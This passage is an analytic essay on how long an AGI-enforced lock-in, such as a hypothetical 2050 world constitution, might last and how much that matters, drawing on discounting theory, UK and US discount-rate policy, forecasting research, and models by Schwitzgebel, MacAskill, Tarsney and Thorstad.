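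Suppose an arrangement is equally likely to have a high or a low hazard, and that either hazard would stay constant. If the arrangement survives its first 10,000 years, it probably has the low hazard, so its estimated chance of surviving further rises with age. People in 2050 cannot wait that long to find out, and 50 years of survival would raise the probability of the low hazard only from 50 to 51 percent.

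One forum model tries to estimate how low the hazard might be if an AGI set out to maintain some state of affairs indefinitely. It puts the yearly chance of that state ending between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion. The higher figure comes from the 99.999 percent reliability target for computer, telephone and electrical systems. This is an odd basis, as the author acknowledges, because the target allows about five minutes of downtime a year and has nothing to do with permanent failure. The lower figure is a guess that AI might be orders of magnitude better than humans at preventing catastrophes.

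These hazards correspond to expected durations of 100,000 years and a trillion years. If every order of magnitude between them were equally likely, the state would have an 82 percent chance of lasting a million years, a 39 percent chance of lasting a billion and a 1.4 percent chance of lasting a trillion. But the author regards the range as only about a 50 percent confidence interval, so the true hazard is about as likely to be outside it as inside. The hazard could well be higher, because an AGI might deliberately end the arrangement after finding a better way to pursue its goals. The model shows how much the state's expected duration depends on the hazard, but it provides almost no evidence about the hazard's size.

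### How far ahead anyone can foresee effects

Even if the constitution of 2050 would last a billion years, someone deciding in 2026 whether to campaign for it would still have to judge whether her campaign would change the outcome and whether that change would remain an improvement in the distant future.

There is little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts are. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and even for precise ones it could be hard to find out what had happened.

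One of the better tests of long-range forecasting is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). It uses forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics because nuclear status and borders rarely change, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

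A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, scores the forecasts by how often they gave a higher probability to a case in which the event happened than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and all the scores on borders were at least 0.75. The paper attributes these results to a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, notes that forecasters classified more than 90 percent of cases correctly. Someone who always predicted no change would also usually have been right, so that figure alone is not strong evidence of skill.

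These results are mildly encouraging for claims about lock-in, which also concern things that are supposed to change slowly. But a million years is 40,000 times as long as the longest forecast in the study, and none of those forecasts had to allow for AGI. Discussion also doesn't reliably settle disagreements about longer periods. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists were more pessimistic than skilled generalist forecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed its views.

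The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2023) that we should ignore effects more than a billion years away, because nothing we can do now can justifiably be expected to have more than a negligible good influence on that period. Part of his argument is that if the universe lasts forever, almost every action may have infinitely many good and bad effects, in which case standard calculations of expected value have no answer. This objection applies to any method that counts all future effects equally, even for ordinary decisions such as whether to give to charity.

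The other two parts concern finite periods. One is that we cannot tell which actions would help. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a deliberately uncomfortable case for nuclear war. Suppose a war has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity but otherwise frightens the survivors into greater caution, which lowers the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 percent per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3 to 14 percent. Schwitzgebel, who is not recommending war, uses the example to show how easily someone can invent a story about the distant future and attach numbers to it.

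The risk of losing a good effect compounds over time. If the effect has a 50 percent chance of disappearing every century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in 10 to the power of a million. Schwitzgebel also tries assumptions that favour lock-in, granting a 1 percent chance that humanity nearly eliminates extinction risk and locks in good values, and after that only a 1 percent chance per million years of losing them. Even so, the values would have a 0.004 percent chance of lasting a billion years once established, or about four in ten million after including the chance of establishing them.

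That calculation uses a single hazard of about 1 in 100 million a year. If there were a 10 percent chance that the true hazard was one in a trillion a year, the established values would have about a 10 percent chance of lasting a billion years, more than 2,000 times Schwitzgebel's figure. (The philosopher Christian Tarsney's model of the far future depends on the same kind of averaging over possible hazards.) The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can justify assigning a probability of 10 percent, or even 0.1 percent, to a hazard that low. The arguments about error correction provide some justification, but much more for the storage of values than for their interpretation.

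Chappell (2022), in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, replies to an earlier version of the claim that we cannot tell what would help. He argues that we should expect health, wealth and knowledge to improve the distant future unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise, because they increase humanity's general ability to solve problems. In the comments, Schwitzgebel answers that greater abilities also make self-destruction easier, and that this may be why the risk of extinction is higher now than in the seventeenth century. Chappell accepts that some technologies are dangerous but thinks we should therefore assess them one by one. Neither persuades the other, but a general tendency for knowledge to be useful seems to be weak support for a prediction about the year one billion.

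Schwitzgebel thinks it is worth making humble guesses about the next thousand years and taking AI risk seriously for its possible effects in six hundred. He thinks we should stop counting effects somewhere between a thousand and a billion years from now. He therefore has little disagreement with people who want to prevent a bad lock-in if the horizon is a thousand years.

MacAskill wrote *Persistent Path-Dependence* largely to answer the idea that effects wash out. He responds to the compounding argument by saying that technology could remove the main causes of past change, so past rates of change are a poor guide to future ones. Schwitzgebel doubts that we could bind creative, intelligent descendants to our values forever, but MacAskill expects people to be able to choose what their descendants want.

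MacAskill also accuses some sceptics of inconsistency. Many of them think an AI takeover is worth preventing because of its effects on the distant future. But a takeover would probably lead to a growing civilisation of AI systems, so calling it bad in the long run means judging that civilisation to be worse than a human one. Anyone willing to make that judgement has no obvious reason to refuse to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. This argument applies to sceptics who make an exception for AI takeover, but not to Schwitzgebel, who also doubts that we can judge the long-run effects of human extinction.

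Some cases are easier to judge than a contest between two countries. MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. Preventing such a person from taking power has a fairly predictable benefit for as long as the dictator, or beings with the same values, would have ruled. That could be decades or a billion years, depending on whether the dictator's AI systems would keep those values, which is the point Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about.

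## How discounting shortens the horizon that matters

Governments and economists usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 3 percent as much as the same benefit now, and one a thousand years away counts for practically nothing. A high enough rate therefore makes a trillion-year lock-in under a cruel dictator hardly worse than one lasting a century or two, even if all the misery it would cause could be foreseen.

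### The parts of a discount rate

Many official rates come from a formula named after the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey. With the chance of catastrophe included, it is

r = ρ + x + μg.

Here ρ is pure time preference, which means giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later, and *x* is the yearly chance that the future does not arrive. The last term allows for growing wealth by multiplying *g*, the yearly growth in consumption per person, by μ, which measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

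HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) set ρ at 0.5 percent, *x* at 1 percent, μ at 1 and *g* at 2 percent, giving a discount rate of 3.5 percent. The UK has since lowered this rate, but the breakdown is still useful for deciding which parts apply to a lock-in.

More than half of the 3.5 percent comes from growing wealth. That makes sense for money, since £1,000 will matter less to people in 2100 if they are much richer than we are. But a year in prison is not half as bad for someone who is twice as rich, and the losses under a bad lock-in would mostly be ones that wealth doesn't reduce. HM Treasury discounted health effects at only 1.5 percent because an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise.

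*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), the independent review that led to the UK's new rate, recommends a different method with nearly the same result. Analysts would convert health into money, let its price rise by about 2 percent a year, and then apply the ordinary rate. Someone assessing a lock-in could similarly drop the wealth term or let the price of freedom rise with incomes, to avoid discounting freedom for a reason that applies only to money.

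Even for money, the wealth term makes little sense over very long periods. Growth of 2 percent a year would make people about 400 million times richer in a thousand years.

It can also fail much sooner if a regime keeps people poor. If consumption stagnates, the growth term is zero. If consumption shrinks by 1 percent a year and μ is 1.25, the term is −1.25 percent, which more than cancels a pure time preference of 0.5 percent. An extra pound would then count for more the later it arrived. By similar reasoning, Freeman and Groom recommend a lower discount rate for projects that help most when society is in decline, such as preparing for pandemics. Their rate for the first 30 years is 1.5 percent, half the rate for ordinary projects.

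Average growth may also hide poverty. Suppose consumption per person grows by 1.5 percent a year for a century, but all the gains go to the owners of AI companies. With μ at 1.25, the wealth term makes an extra pound in 2126 count for 16 percent of a pound today. But an extra pound would be worth as much to everyone else as it is now, because their incomes never rose, so the calculation would understate its value to them sixfold. Freeman and Groom would correct this by giving more weight to benefits for poorer people. They also advise thinking carefully about whether to use mean or median consumption, and in this example the median would give the right answer.

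The chance of extinction is a valid reason to discount future wellbeing, since people who never exist cannot suffer under a constitution. But the 1 percent in the UK formula is a poor estimate of that chance. A 1 percent risk of extinction each year would give humanity only a 37 percent chance of surviving the next century. Freeman and Groom point out that the figure mixed existential risk with individual deaths and the risk that projects become obsolete, in unspecified proportions. They would keep it at 1 percent but justify it as an allowance for the fact that most projects pay off least when the economy is doing badly.

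### How much of the loss lies beyond a given date

Suppose a lock-in causes the same loss of wellbeing, *v*, every year forever, and set aside the risk of extinction for now. The present value of the whole loss is v/ρ. The part that comes after *T* years has a present value of exp(−ρT) × v/ρ, so its share of the total is

exp(−ρT).

The table gives this share at five rates, counting from 2026.

| Yearly rate | Share beyond 2100 | Share beyond 1,000 years | Share beyond 1 million years |
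|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 7% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 0.5% | 69% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a loss that lasts forever counts as much as 100 years of loss at today's weight, and the first thousand years account for all but 0.005 percent of that total. Extending a lock-in from a thousand years to a trillion adds the equivalent of less than two days of loss at today's weight. Someone who discounts wellbeing at this rate therefore has almost no reason to care which of the two durations is correct.

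Discounting also makes the onset date more important than the duration. Suppose the AI-enforced constitution of 2050 would be harmful and last a trillion years. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, limiting it to 100 years would reduce the harm by only 3 percent, while delaying its adoption until 2099 would reduce it by 82 percent. At a rate of one in a million, the delay would barely reduce the harm, while the limit would reduce it by 99.99 percent.

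Longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future, is unlikely to be true at the higher discount rates. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney treats the far future as beginning 1,000 years from now. At a 1 percent discount rate, a constant annual loss after that point could outweigh a constant annual loss before it only if the later loss were about 22,000 times as large.

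### Arguments over pure time preference

Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination. Wilkinson (2023) likewise argues in *How to neglect the long term* that being born in 2960 rather than 1960 does not change the moral value of a person's wellbeing, or the importance of helping them if we can do it just as easily and predictably.

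At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, torturing 22,000 people a thousand years from now counts as about as bad as torturing one person today. At 3.5 percent, it would take more than a quadrillion victims.

The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1992 that the usual reasons for discounting concern factors that only tend to accompany time. Effects in the distant future are harder to predict, and the people they reach may be richer. But we can allow for uncertainty and wealth directly, and once we do, these reasons don't justify a further discount for time itself. Effects on the other side of the world are also often harder to predict, yet nobody proposes giving people's wellbeing less weight for each mile of distance.

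Defenders of pure time preference often appeal to partiality. Parents may favor their own children over strangers, so perhaps people may also favor their own generation and their grandchildren's over people in the year 3000. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that morality allows each generation to give its own interests extra weight.

Parfit replied that such ties do not keep weakening forever. Someone born in 3026 and someone born in 30,026 are equally strangers to us. Suppose our concern halves with every 30-year generation for 300 years and then stays at about a thousandth of its present level. The loss from a thousand-year lock-in would be about 44 times *v*, and the loss from a million-year one about 1,000 times *v*, more than 20 times as much. If concern instead kept halving every 30 years forever, the two would be equally bad. Partiality can therefore justify caring less about the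 distant future as a whole, but not ignoring differences in length between long lock-ins. It is also a better excuse for giving strangers less help than for harming them, as the founders of an oppressive constitution would.

Another defence is that without pure time preference, the present generation would have to make extreme sacrifices. In a simple model where savings earn a constant return *R*, the best path for consumption grows at (R − ρ)/μ a year. Sustaining that growth requires people to save the following share of their income:

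(R − ρ)/(μR).

With a return of 4 percent, μ at 1 and ρ at 0.1 percent, they would have to save 97.5 percent. The economist Partha Dasgupta used this figure to criticize the Stern Review, the UK government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which set μ and ρ at those values.

This objection depends partly on the other assumptions. Setting μ at 2 halves the required saving, and technology that improves without extra saving reduces it further. Cowen and Parfit also replied more generally that if morality cannot demand such sacrifices, we should say so directly and limit them. Pretending that later people matter less also affects cases where nobody has to sacrifice much. For example, if a government could prevent a million-year tyranny by rewording a treaty in an afternoon, the fear of having to save nearly all our income would not justify counting most of those years as nothing.

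For assessing a lock-in, the case against pure time preference seems stronger, but experts have not settled the matter. Freeman and Groom consider both 0 and 0.5 percent plausible and keep 0.5 percent for ordinary projects, but note that good evidence on society's preferences is scarce. A rate of 0.5 percent would hardly affect a decision about a bridge, but it reduces the share of a constant loss that lies beyond 1,000 years to 0.7 percent. With no discounting and no risk of an end, almost all of the loss lies beyond that point.

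### Extinction risk and the combined rule

The Stern Review mostly rejected pure time preference but still used a rate of 0.1 percent a year to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. That rate implies a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. Adding 1.3 percent to account for growing wealth brought the overall discount rate to about 1.4 percent.

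A 0.1 percent extinction risk discounts the future by the same amount as a 0.1 percent pure time preference, but for a very different reason. If humanity became safer, Stern's reasoning would support a lower rate, while a rate based on impatience would not change.

The constitution of 2050 could also end while humanity survived. Let *h* be its yearly hazard. The weight we give to a year of loss *t* years from now is exp(−ρt), the probability that humanity still exists is exp(−xt), and the probability that the constitution is still in force if humanity exists is exp(−ht). Multiplying these by *v* gives the expected loss for that year, and adding up all future years gives

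value = v/(ρ + x + h).

A 0.1 percent pure time preference, a 0.1 percent extinction risk and a 0.1 percent risk of revolution therefore reduce the total by the same amount. The formula gives the value of a good lock-in if *v* is a benefit, or the harm of a bad one if *v* is a loss.

The next table shows what happens when the constitution becomes a thousand times more stable, so that *h* falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

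| Pure time preference | Extinction hazard | Value before | Value after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 99v | 99v | 0.01% |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 999v | 1,000v | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 9,901v | 10,000v | 1% |
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 500,000v | 999,000v | about double |
| 0 | 1 in 1 billion | 999,000v | 500 million v | about 500 times |

The largest of the three rates mostly determines the total. Making a lock-in permanent can multiply its value by at most 1 + h/(ρ + x), so extra stability matters much only if *h* is large compared with ρ + x. For example, reducing the constitution's hazard from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly matter if humanity had a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying out each year.

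Lower extinction risk also makes a bad lock-in worse. With *h* at 1 in a million and no pure time preference, reducing *x* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million multiplies the harm by about 50. The same change multiplies the value of an equally stable good future just as much, so this is not a reason to leave humanity at risk. But reducing extinction risk does strengthen the case for working to prevent bad lock-ins.

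Assuming constant hazards, as the formula does, can change the answer enormously. Suppose extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year for the next 200 years and then falls to one in a million, while the constitution's hazard is one in a million a year throughout. The total is about 409,000*v*. If extinction risk stayed at 0.1 percent forever, the total would be only 999*v*. The 200 years of higher risk reduce the value of the future by less than a fifth, so Stern's 0.1 percent could be a good estimate for the present but very misleading for a lock-in. The value would be higher still if *v* grew as civilisation settled space.

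The hazards also may not be independent. A world government that used AI to watch everyone might prevent both revolutions and engineered pandemics, which would lower both *x* and *h*. If the subjects of a lock-in are AI systems that can live without humans, human extinction would not end it. In that case *x* should be the chance that the AI civilisation ends, which might be much smaller.

Tarsney points out that how long an effort makes a difference depends on the persistence of the alternative as well as that of the intended state. Suppose campaigners defeat the constitution in 2050, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that another coalition imposes an identical one. The benefit of their victory lasts about a century on average, even if the constitution would have lasted a billion years. The *h* used to value the campaign should therefore be the yearly chance that the two histories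 become alike, which here is the constitution's own hazard plus 1 percentage point.

### Declining rates and official schedules

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that if we do not know the right discount rate, the rate we use should fall over time towards the lowest one we consider possible. The reasoning is the same as for uncertain hazards. Suppose discount rates of 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely to be right. Averaging the weights they give to a benefit ten years away is equivalent to discounting it at 2.8 percent. For a benefit a thousand years away, the equivalent rate is about 1.1 percent.

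In 2001, Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists what discount rate they would use for climate change and turned their answers into a schedule. The rate started at 4 percent, fell in steps to 1 percent, and reached zero after 300 years. Long lock-ins matter again under this schedule because every year after the first 300 has the same weight, about 1.7 percent of the present year's. The discounted loss is about 58 times *v* for a thousand-year lock-in and about 17,000 times *v* for a million-year one. Without some hazard that could end the lock-in, the total has no upper limit.

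Official discount rate schedules also decline, but not to zero. The next table shows the UK's schedules before October 2026 and the replacement that Freeman and Groom recommended.

| UK schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | After year 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before October 2026 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | none |
| Health, before October 2026 | 1.5% | 1.29% | 1.07% | none |
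| Without pure time preference, before October 2026 | 3.0% | 2.57% | 2.14% | falls to 0.86% after year 300 |
| Recommended in June 2026 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | separate analysis of welfare |

For proposals with effects beyond 50 years, HM Treasury required a second calculation without pure time preference. It cited Stern's conclusion that pure time preference was ethically indefensible for decisions involving large and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. But the second calculation still discounted for growing wealth and kept the 1 percent for catastrophic risk. Under it, all the years after the first 300 together count for only about as much as five months of loss today, however long a lock-in lasts.

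The UK also used a cut-off: since 2018, the Green Book, the government's manual for assessing spending, has limited the main present-value calculations to 125 years, according to an HM Treasury policy paper on the discount rate. At the health rate, a year of life in year 125 still had 21 percent of the weight of one today. If the final rate had continued forever, about a quarter of the discounted value of a constant loss would have come after the cut-off. The cut-off could therefore affect the estimated loss of wellbeing under a lock-in more than a small change in the rate would.

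HM Treasury's *The Green Book* changed its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, and its main rate is now 3 percent. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part (University of York, 2026), and promised to reconsider the rate every five years. At a constant 3 percent, about 11 percent of the present value of a loss that stays the same each year falls after 2100, compared with 7 percent at the old rate.

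Freeman and Groom do not think a standard schedule of discount rates can handle very long periods, partly because small errors compound. Lowering the rate from 1 percent to 0.75 percent raises the weight on a benefit a century away by 28 percent, but it raises the weight on one a thousand years away about twelvefold. Using UK data on consumption from 1830 to 2025, they find that ordinary swings in growth are too small to make the rate decline much. Only uncertainty about whether the economy might settle into much slower growth does that, lowering the rate by about 0.75 percentage points over a century, with little further decline. This is mainly a reason to discount future money less, so it offers little guidance on how to weigh freedom in the year 3000.

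They also recommend that the government stop running the second calculation, which leaves out pure time preference. Projects that affect several generations would instead include a list of their undiscounted effects over time, so that people could debate fairness separately. For a lock-in, the list would show that one constitution harms people for a century and another for a million years, even if both had almost the same present value.

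They think the largest projects need a separate analysis, partly because these projects may change the growth rate of the whole economy, which the discount rate takes as given. An AI-enforced world constitution would surely change that growth rate. Where environmental damage is irreversible, they prefer methods that put a value on keeping options open, much as Sunstein does.

US policy has moved in the opposite direction. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* recounts that in 2023 the Biden administration replaced the discount rates for regulations, which were 7 percent for effects on investment and 3 percent for effects on consumption, with a single rate of 2 percent. That rate declined for effects later in the century and beyond. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office rescinded the new guidance in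 February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. The 2003 version lets agencies test a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations, but that rate must be above zero.

*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the 2023 guidance for federal spending programmes and reinstated the 1992 version, whose standard discount rate is 7 percent. At that rate, only about 0.6 percent of the discounted value of a constant loss comes from the years after 2100, so an agency would value a lock-in that ended in 2100 almost the same as one that never ended.

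## How the stakes grow with the horizon

Without discounting, a lock-in that does the same harm every year does a thousand times as much harm in a million years as in a thousand. But if a similar lock-in would have come about later without its founders, they are responsible only for the harm done before then.

### Years that would have gone the same way anyway

MacAskill and colleagues allow for this by adding contingency to the two factors of significance and persistence. Contingency is the share of an arrangement's duration that would not have occurred without the event being assessed. The value of the event is then

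significance × persistence × contingency.

Suppose a harmful lock-in causes a loss of *v* every year for a million years. If its founders had failed, another coalition would have set up much the same order 10,000 years later, and that order would have ended on the same date. Only the first 10,000 years are due to the founders, so the contingency is 1 percent and the harm they caused is *v* × 1,000,000 × 0.01, or 10,000*v*. If the lock-in lasted a billion years instead, its persistence would be a thousand times greater and its contingency a thousand times smaller, so the harm would still be 10,000*v*.

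The longer horizon matters only if there is some chance that nothing similar would have followed. If that chance is 20 percent, the expected harm is about 208,000*v* for the million-year lock-in and 200 million *v* for the billion-year one, and nearly all of it comes from that 20 percent chance.

### When value grows with the cube of time

These calculations assume that each year matters equally. If a civilisation spreads through space, later years could matter far more, because far more people would be alive. Tarsney built a model to test whether this growth in population outweighs the difficulty of making a difference that lasts. The model's worked example is about preventing extinction, not lock-in.

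A donor has $1 million. Spent on health programmes in poor countries, it would save about 333 lives, or roughly 10,000 years of healthy life. Tarsney uses this as the unit of value. The alternative is to spend the money on reducing the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. The expected value of doing so is

p × ∫ [E + S × n(t)] × exp(−rt) dt,

where *t* is the number of years after that first millennium.

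The first factor, *p*, is how much the donation raises humanity's chance of surviving the millennium. Tarsney assumes that if everyone alive worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so *p* is 2 in 100 trillion. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since the first efforts at a neglected problem usually achieve the most. Another estimate, that $100 billion could cut the risk by one percentage point, implies a *p* of 1 in 10 million.

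The bracketed term is the value of having a civilisation in year *t*. *E* is the value of life on Earth, which stays at about today's level. *S* is the value of each settled star system, which has 300 million people on average, and *n(t)* is the number of systems settled by year *t*. Settlers set out at the start of the period and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume of space they occupy grows with the cube of the time elapsed.

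The last factor is the probability that the donation still makes a difference. Tarsney supposes that nullifying events occur at a constant yearly rate *r*. After one of these, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first millennium. Some are catastrophes that destroy the civilisation the donor helped to save. Others, such as the evolution of another intelligent species or the arrival of aliens, would have put another civilisation in humanity's place if humanity had died out. The probability is therefore exp(−*rt*), and *r* works like a discount rate.

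The table gives the donation's value as a multiple of the health programmes' value, both for this model and for one in which humanity never leaves Earth.

| Nullifying events per year (*r*) | Value if humanity settles space | Time by which 99% of that value has come | Value if humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 540 years | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 10,000 years | 0.000012 |
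| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 100,000 years | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 1 million years | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 5.6 million years | 0.012 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.4 billion | 83 million years | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1 billion years | 1.2 |

If humanity settles space, preventing extinction is the better use of the money as long as *r* is below about 1.35 in 10,000 a year. If humanity stays on Earth, *r* must be below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. Tarsney considers the first threshold plausible but not obvious, and the second extremely demanding.

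Reducing *r* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million raises the donation's value by more than 17 orders of magnitude with space settlement, but by only six without it. When *r* becomes ten times smaller, the effect lasts ten times longer, and by the end of that time the settlers could occupy a thousand times as much space, so the donation can become 10,000 times as valuable. The increase is smaller once the settlers have filled the Milky Way, after about 1.3 million years, because stars are much sparser beyond it.

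Growth might also stop altogether. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's cost-effectiveness model for the research group Rethink Priorities includes an option in which value rises quickly and then levels off at a cap. After that, an effect that lasts ten times as long is worth about ten times as much, as it is on Earth.

The Earth-bound result depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If *p* were 1 in 10 billion and the solar system eventually held a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the donation would beat the health programmes for any *r* below 0.6 percent a year. The case for caring about the far future doesn't require people to settle other stars, though it is much easier to make if they do.

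### From extinction to lock-in

For a lock-in, *r* is the rate at which the lock-in ends plus the rate at which a similar one would have arisen anyway. If an AI-enforced constitution has a 1-in-100-million chance of ending each year, but a world without one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting one each year, *r* is about 1 in 1,000. With the other inputs unchanged, a donation to influence whether this constitution came about would be worth only 0.00034 times as much as one to the health programmes, even though the constitution would last 100 million years on average.

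Tarsney thinks *r* may well be higher for institutions and values than for extinction, because people can undo reforms fairly easily or achieve them later if they fail the first time. Efforts to reduce extinction risk may therefore have higher expected value than efforts to change institutions or values. AGI might weaken the first of these reasons, since a lock-in could be extremely hard to undo if Finnveden and colleagues are right about AGI-run institutions. But *r* could stay high, because the same technology would give every later coalition the means to set up a similar order.

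Contests between two incompatible orders would make the most lasting difference when either order would endure. Suppose two rival coalitions could each impose a constitution on the world in 2050, and the winner would prevent the other from ever trying again. Either constitution would last a very long time, and so would the difference between the two possible worlds. But if only one coalition wanted a lock-in, defeating it might just leave the world open to the next coalition that tried.

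The other inputs would change too. Two constitutions might differ in value much less than survival and extinction do. If the difference per star were a tenth as large, the threshold for *r* would fall only from 1.35 to about 0.76 in 10,000, so an error in *r* matters much more than an equal error in the value at stake.

The figures for space settlement apply only if the constitution governs the new star systems as well as Earth. If each colony writes its own, the Earth-bound figures are a better guide, even in a civilisation that fills the galaxy.

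Tarsney also raises the possibility that a large civilisation survives for a very long time but drifts between good and bad institutions, so that its existence is worth almost nothing on average. He doubts this, since the good and bad periods would have to cancel almost exactly. If civilisations do drift this way, saving one from extinction would do little lasting good unless its better features also persisted, which lock-in might ensure.

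### Small chances of enormous durations

Nobody knows *r* for the distant future, and this uncertainty favours the long-term option. Suppose the donor sees a 99.9 percent chance that *r* is 1 in 1,000 and a 0.1 percent chance that it is 1 in a million. Assuming space settlement, the donation is worth 0.00034 times as much as the health programmes in the first case and 47 million times as much in the second. Its expected value is about 47,000 times that of the health programmes, and almost all of this comes from the case the donor considers very unlikely.

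Tarsney goes further and gives space settlement itself only a 1-in-1,000 chance. The donation is still worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround stars with computers running vast numbers of happy simulated minds raises this to about 160 billion times. An anonymous reviewer suggested that this probability could be as low as 1 in 10 to the power of 1,000, which would remove the computers' contribution to the estimate. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, because the technology seems feasible and future people would have understandable reasons to build it.

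Many people are suspicious of letting tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes settle a choice, which philosophers call fanaticism. Under the pessimistic assumptions, the donation's advantage could depend on a chain of events with a probability of 1 in 10^18 or less. A donor who gave $1 million every day for as long as the universe has existed would almost certainly never see that chain occur.

Tarsney suggests measuring how far a choice depends on such outcomes by finding how much probability one must ignore, from the best and worst cases, before the other option becomes preferable. Donors who accept more optimistic estimates, including a *p* of 1 in 10 million, might have to ignore outcomes with a total probability of 1 in 100 million or more. That is still tiny, but at least ten billion times larger than the probability in the pessimistic case.

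One reply to the charge is that fanaticism is hard to avoid without making strange choices elsewhere. Imagine a series of trades, each of which lowers the chance of a benefit by 1 percent of its current value but doubles the benefit's size. Each trade looks attractive, but after 2,000 of them, a guaranteed benefit has become a two-in-a-billion chance of an almost unimaginably large one. Anyone who objects to the final gamble has to refuse at least one of these trades.

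Tarsney also has a theory that lets people ignore some small probabilities but not others. It uses stochastic dominance, a rule under which one option beats another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. The total includes everything of value in the world, most of which the choice does not affect. The more uncertain people are about that background value, the fewer small probabilities the rule lets them ignore. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty is probably great enough to require preventing extinction when that has the higher expected value, but considers the case borderline.

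The charge is weaker when the person choosing has real power. A donor with $1 million has almost no chance of changing the outcome, whereas a state whose refusal would stop the coalition of 2050 has a very large one. If the constitution had a 10 percent chance of lasting a billion years, there would be nothing fanatical about taking that chance seriously. (Whether anyone can justify such a probability is the question that divides Schwitzgebel from his critics.)

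Growth in value makes the problem much worse than duration alone does. The table shows this for a lock-in that will most likely end soon but has some chance of each of three very low hazard rates. It gives the contribution of each possibility to the lock-in's expected value, first if every year matters equally and then if value grows with the cube of time.

| Yearly hazard | Probability | Contribution with equal years | Contribution with cubic growth, relative to the first row |
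|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 100,000*v* | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 million *v* | 10 billion |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10 million | 100,000*v* | 10¹⁸ |

If every year matters equally, someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million loses only about 8 percent of the total. With cubic growth, ignoring them makes the total 100 million times smaller. People who want to avoid fanaticism can therefore still care about very long lock-ins, but they need to be cautious about claims that combine very long duration with continuing expansion.

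### Whether extinction risk caps the stakes

A lock-in cannot matter for a million years if its subjects die out in a few centuries. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses the same reasoning to argue that preventing extinction does not have astronomical value. Many people who want to prevent extinction believe the risk is high, perhaps 20 percent this century. Thorstad points out that if the risk stays that high, the future they are trying to save is short.

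In the simplest version, every century of human life has the same value and the same risk *r* of being the last. (Here *r* is a risk per century, not the yearly rate of nullifying events.) The expected value of the future, in centuries, is

(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20 percent per century, that is four centuries. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. This raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth 1/*r* centuries, including the present one. The two *r*'s cancel, so the benefit is *f* centuries. Cutting the risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth half a century, and so is cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century.

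Thorstad then tries assumptions more favourable to the astronomical view. The next table gives the value of cutting the risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the value of the present century.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
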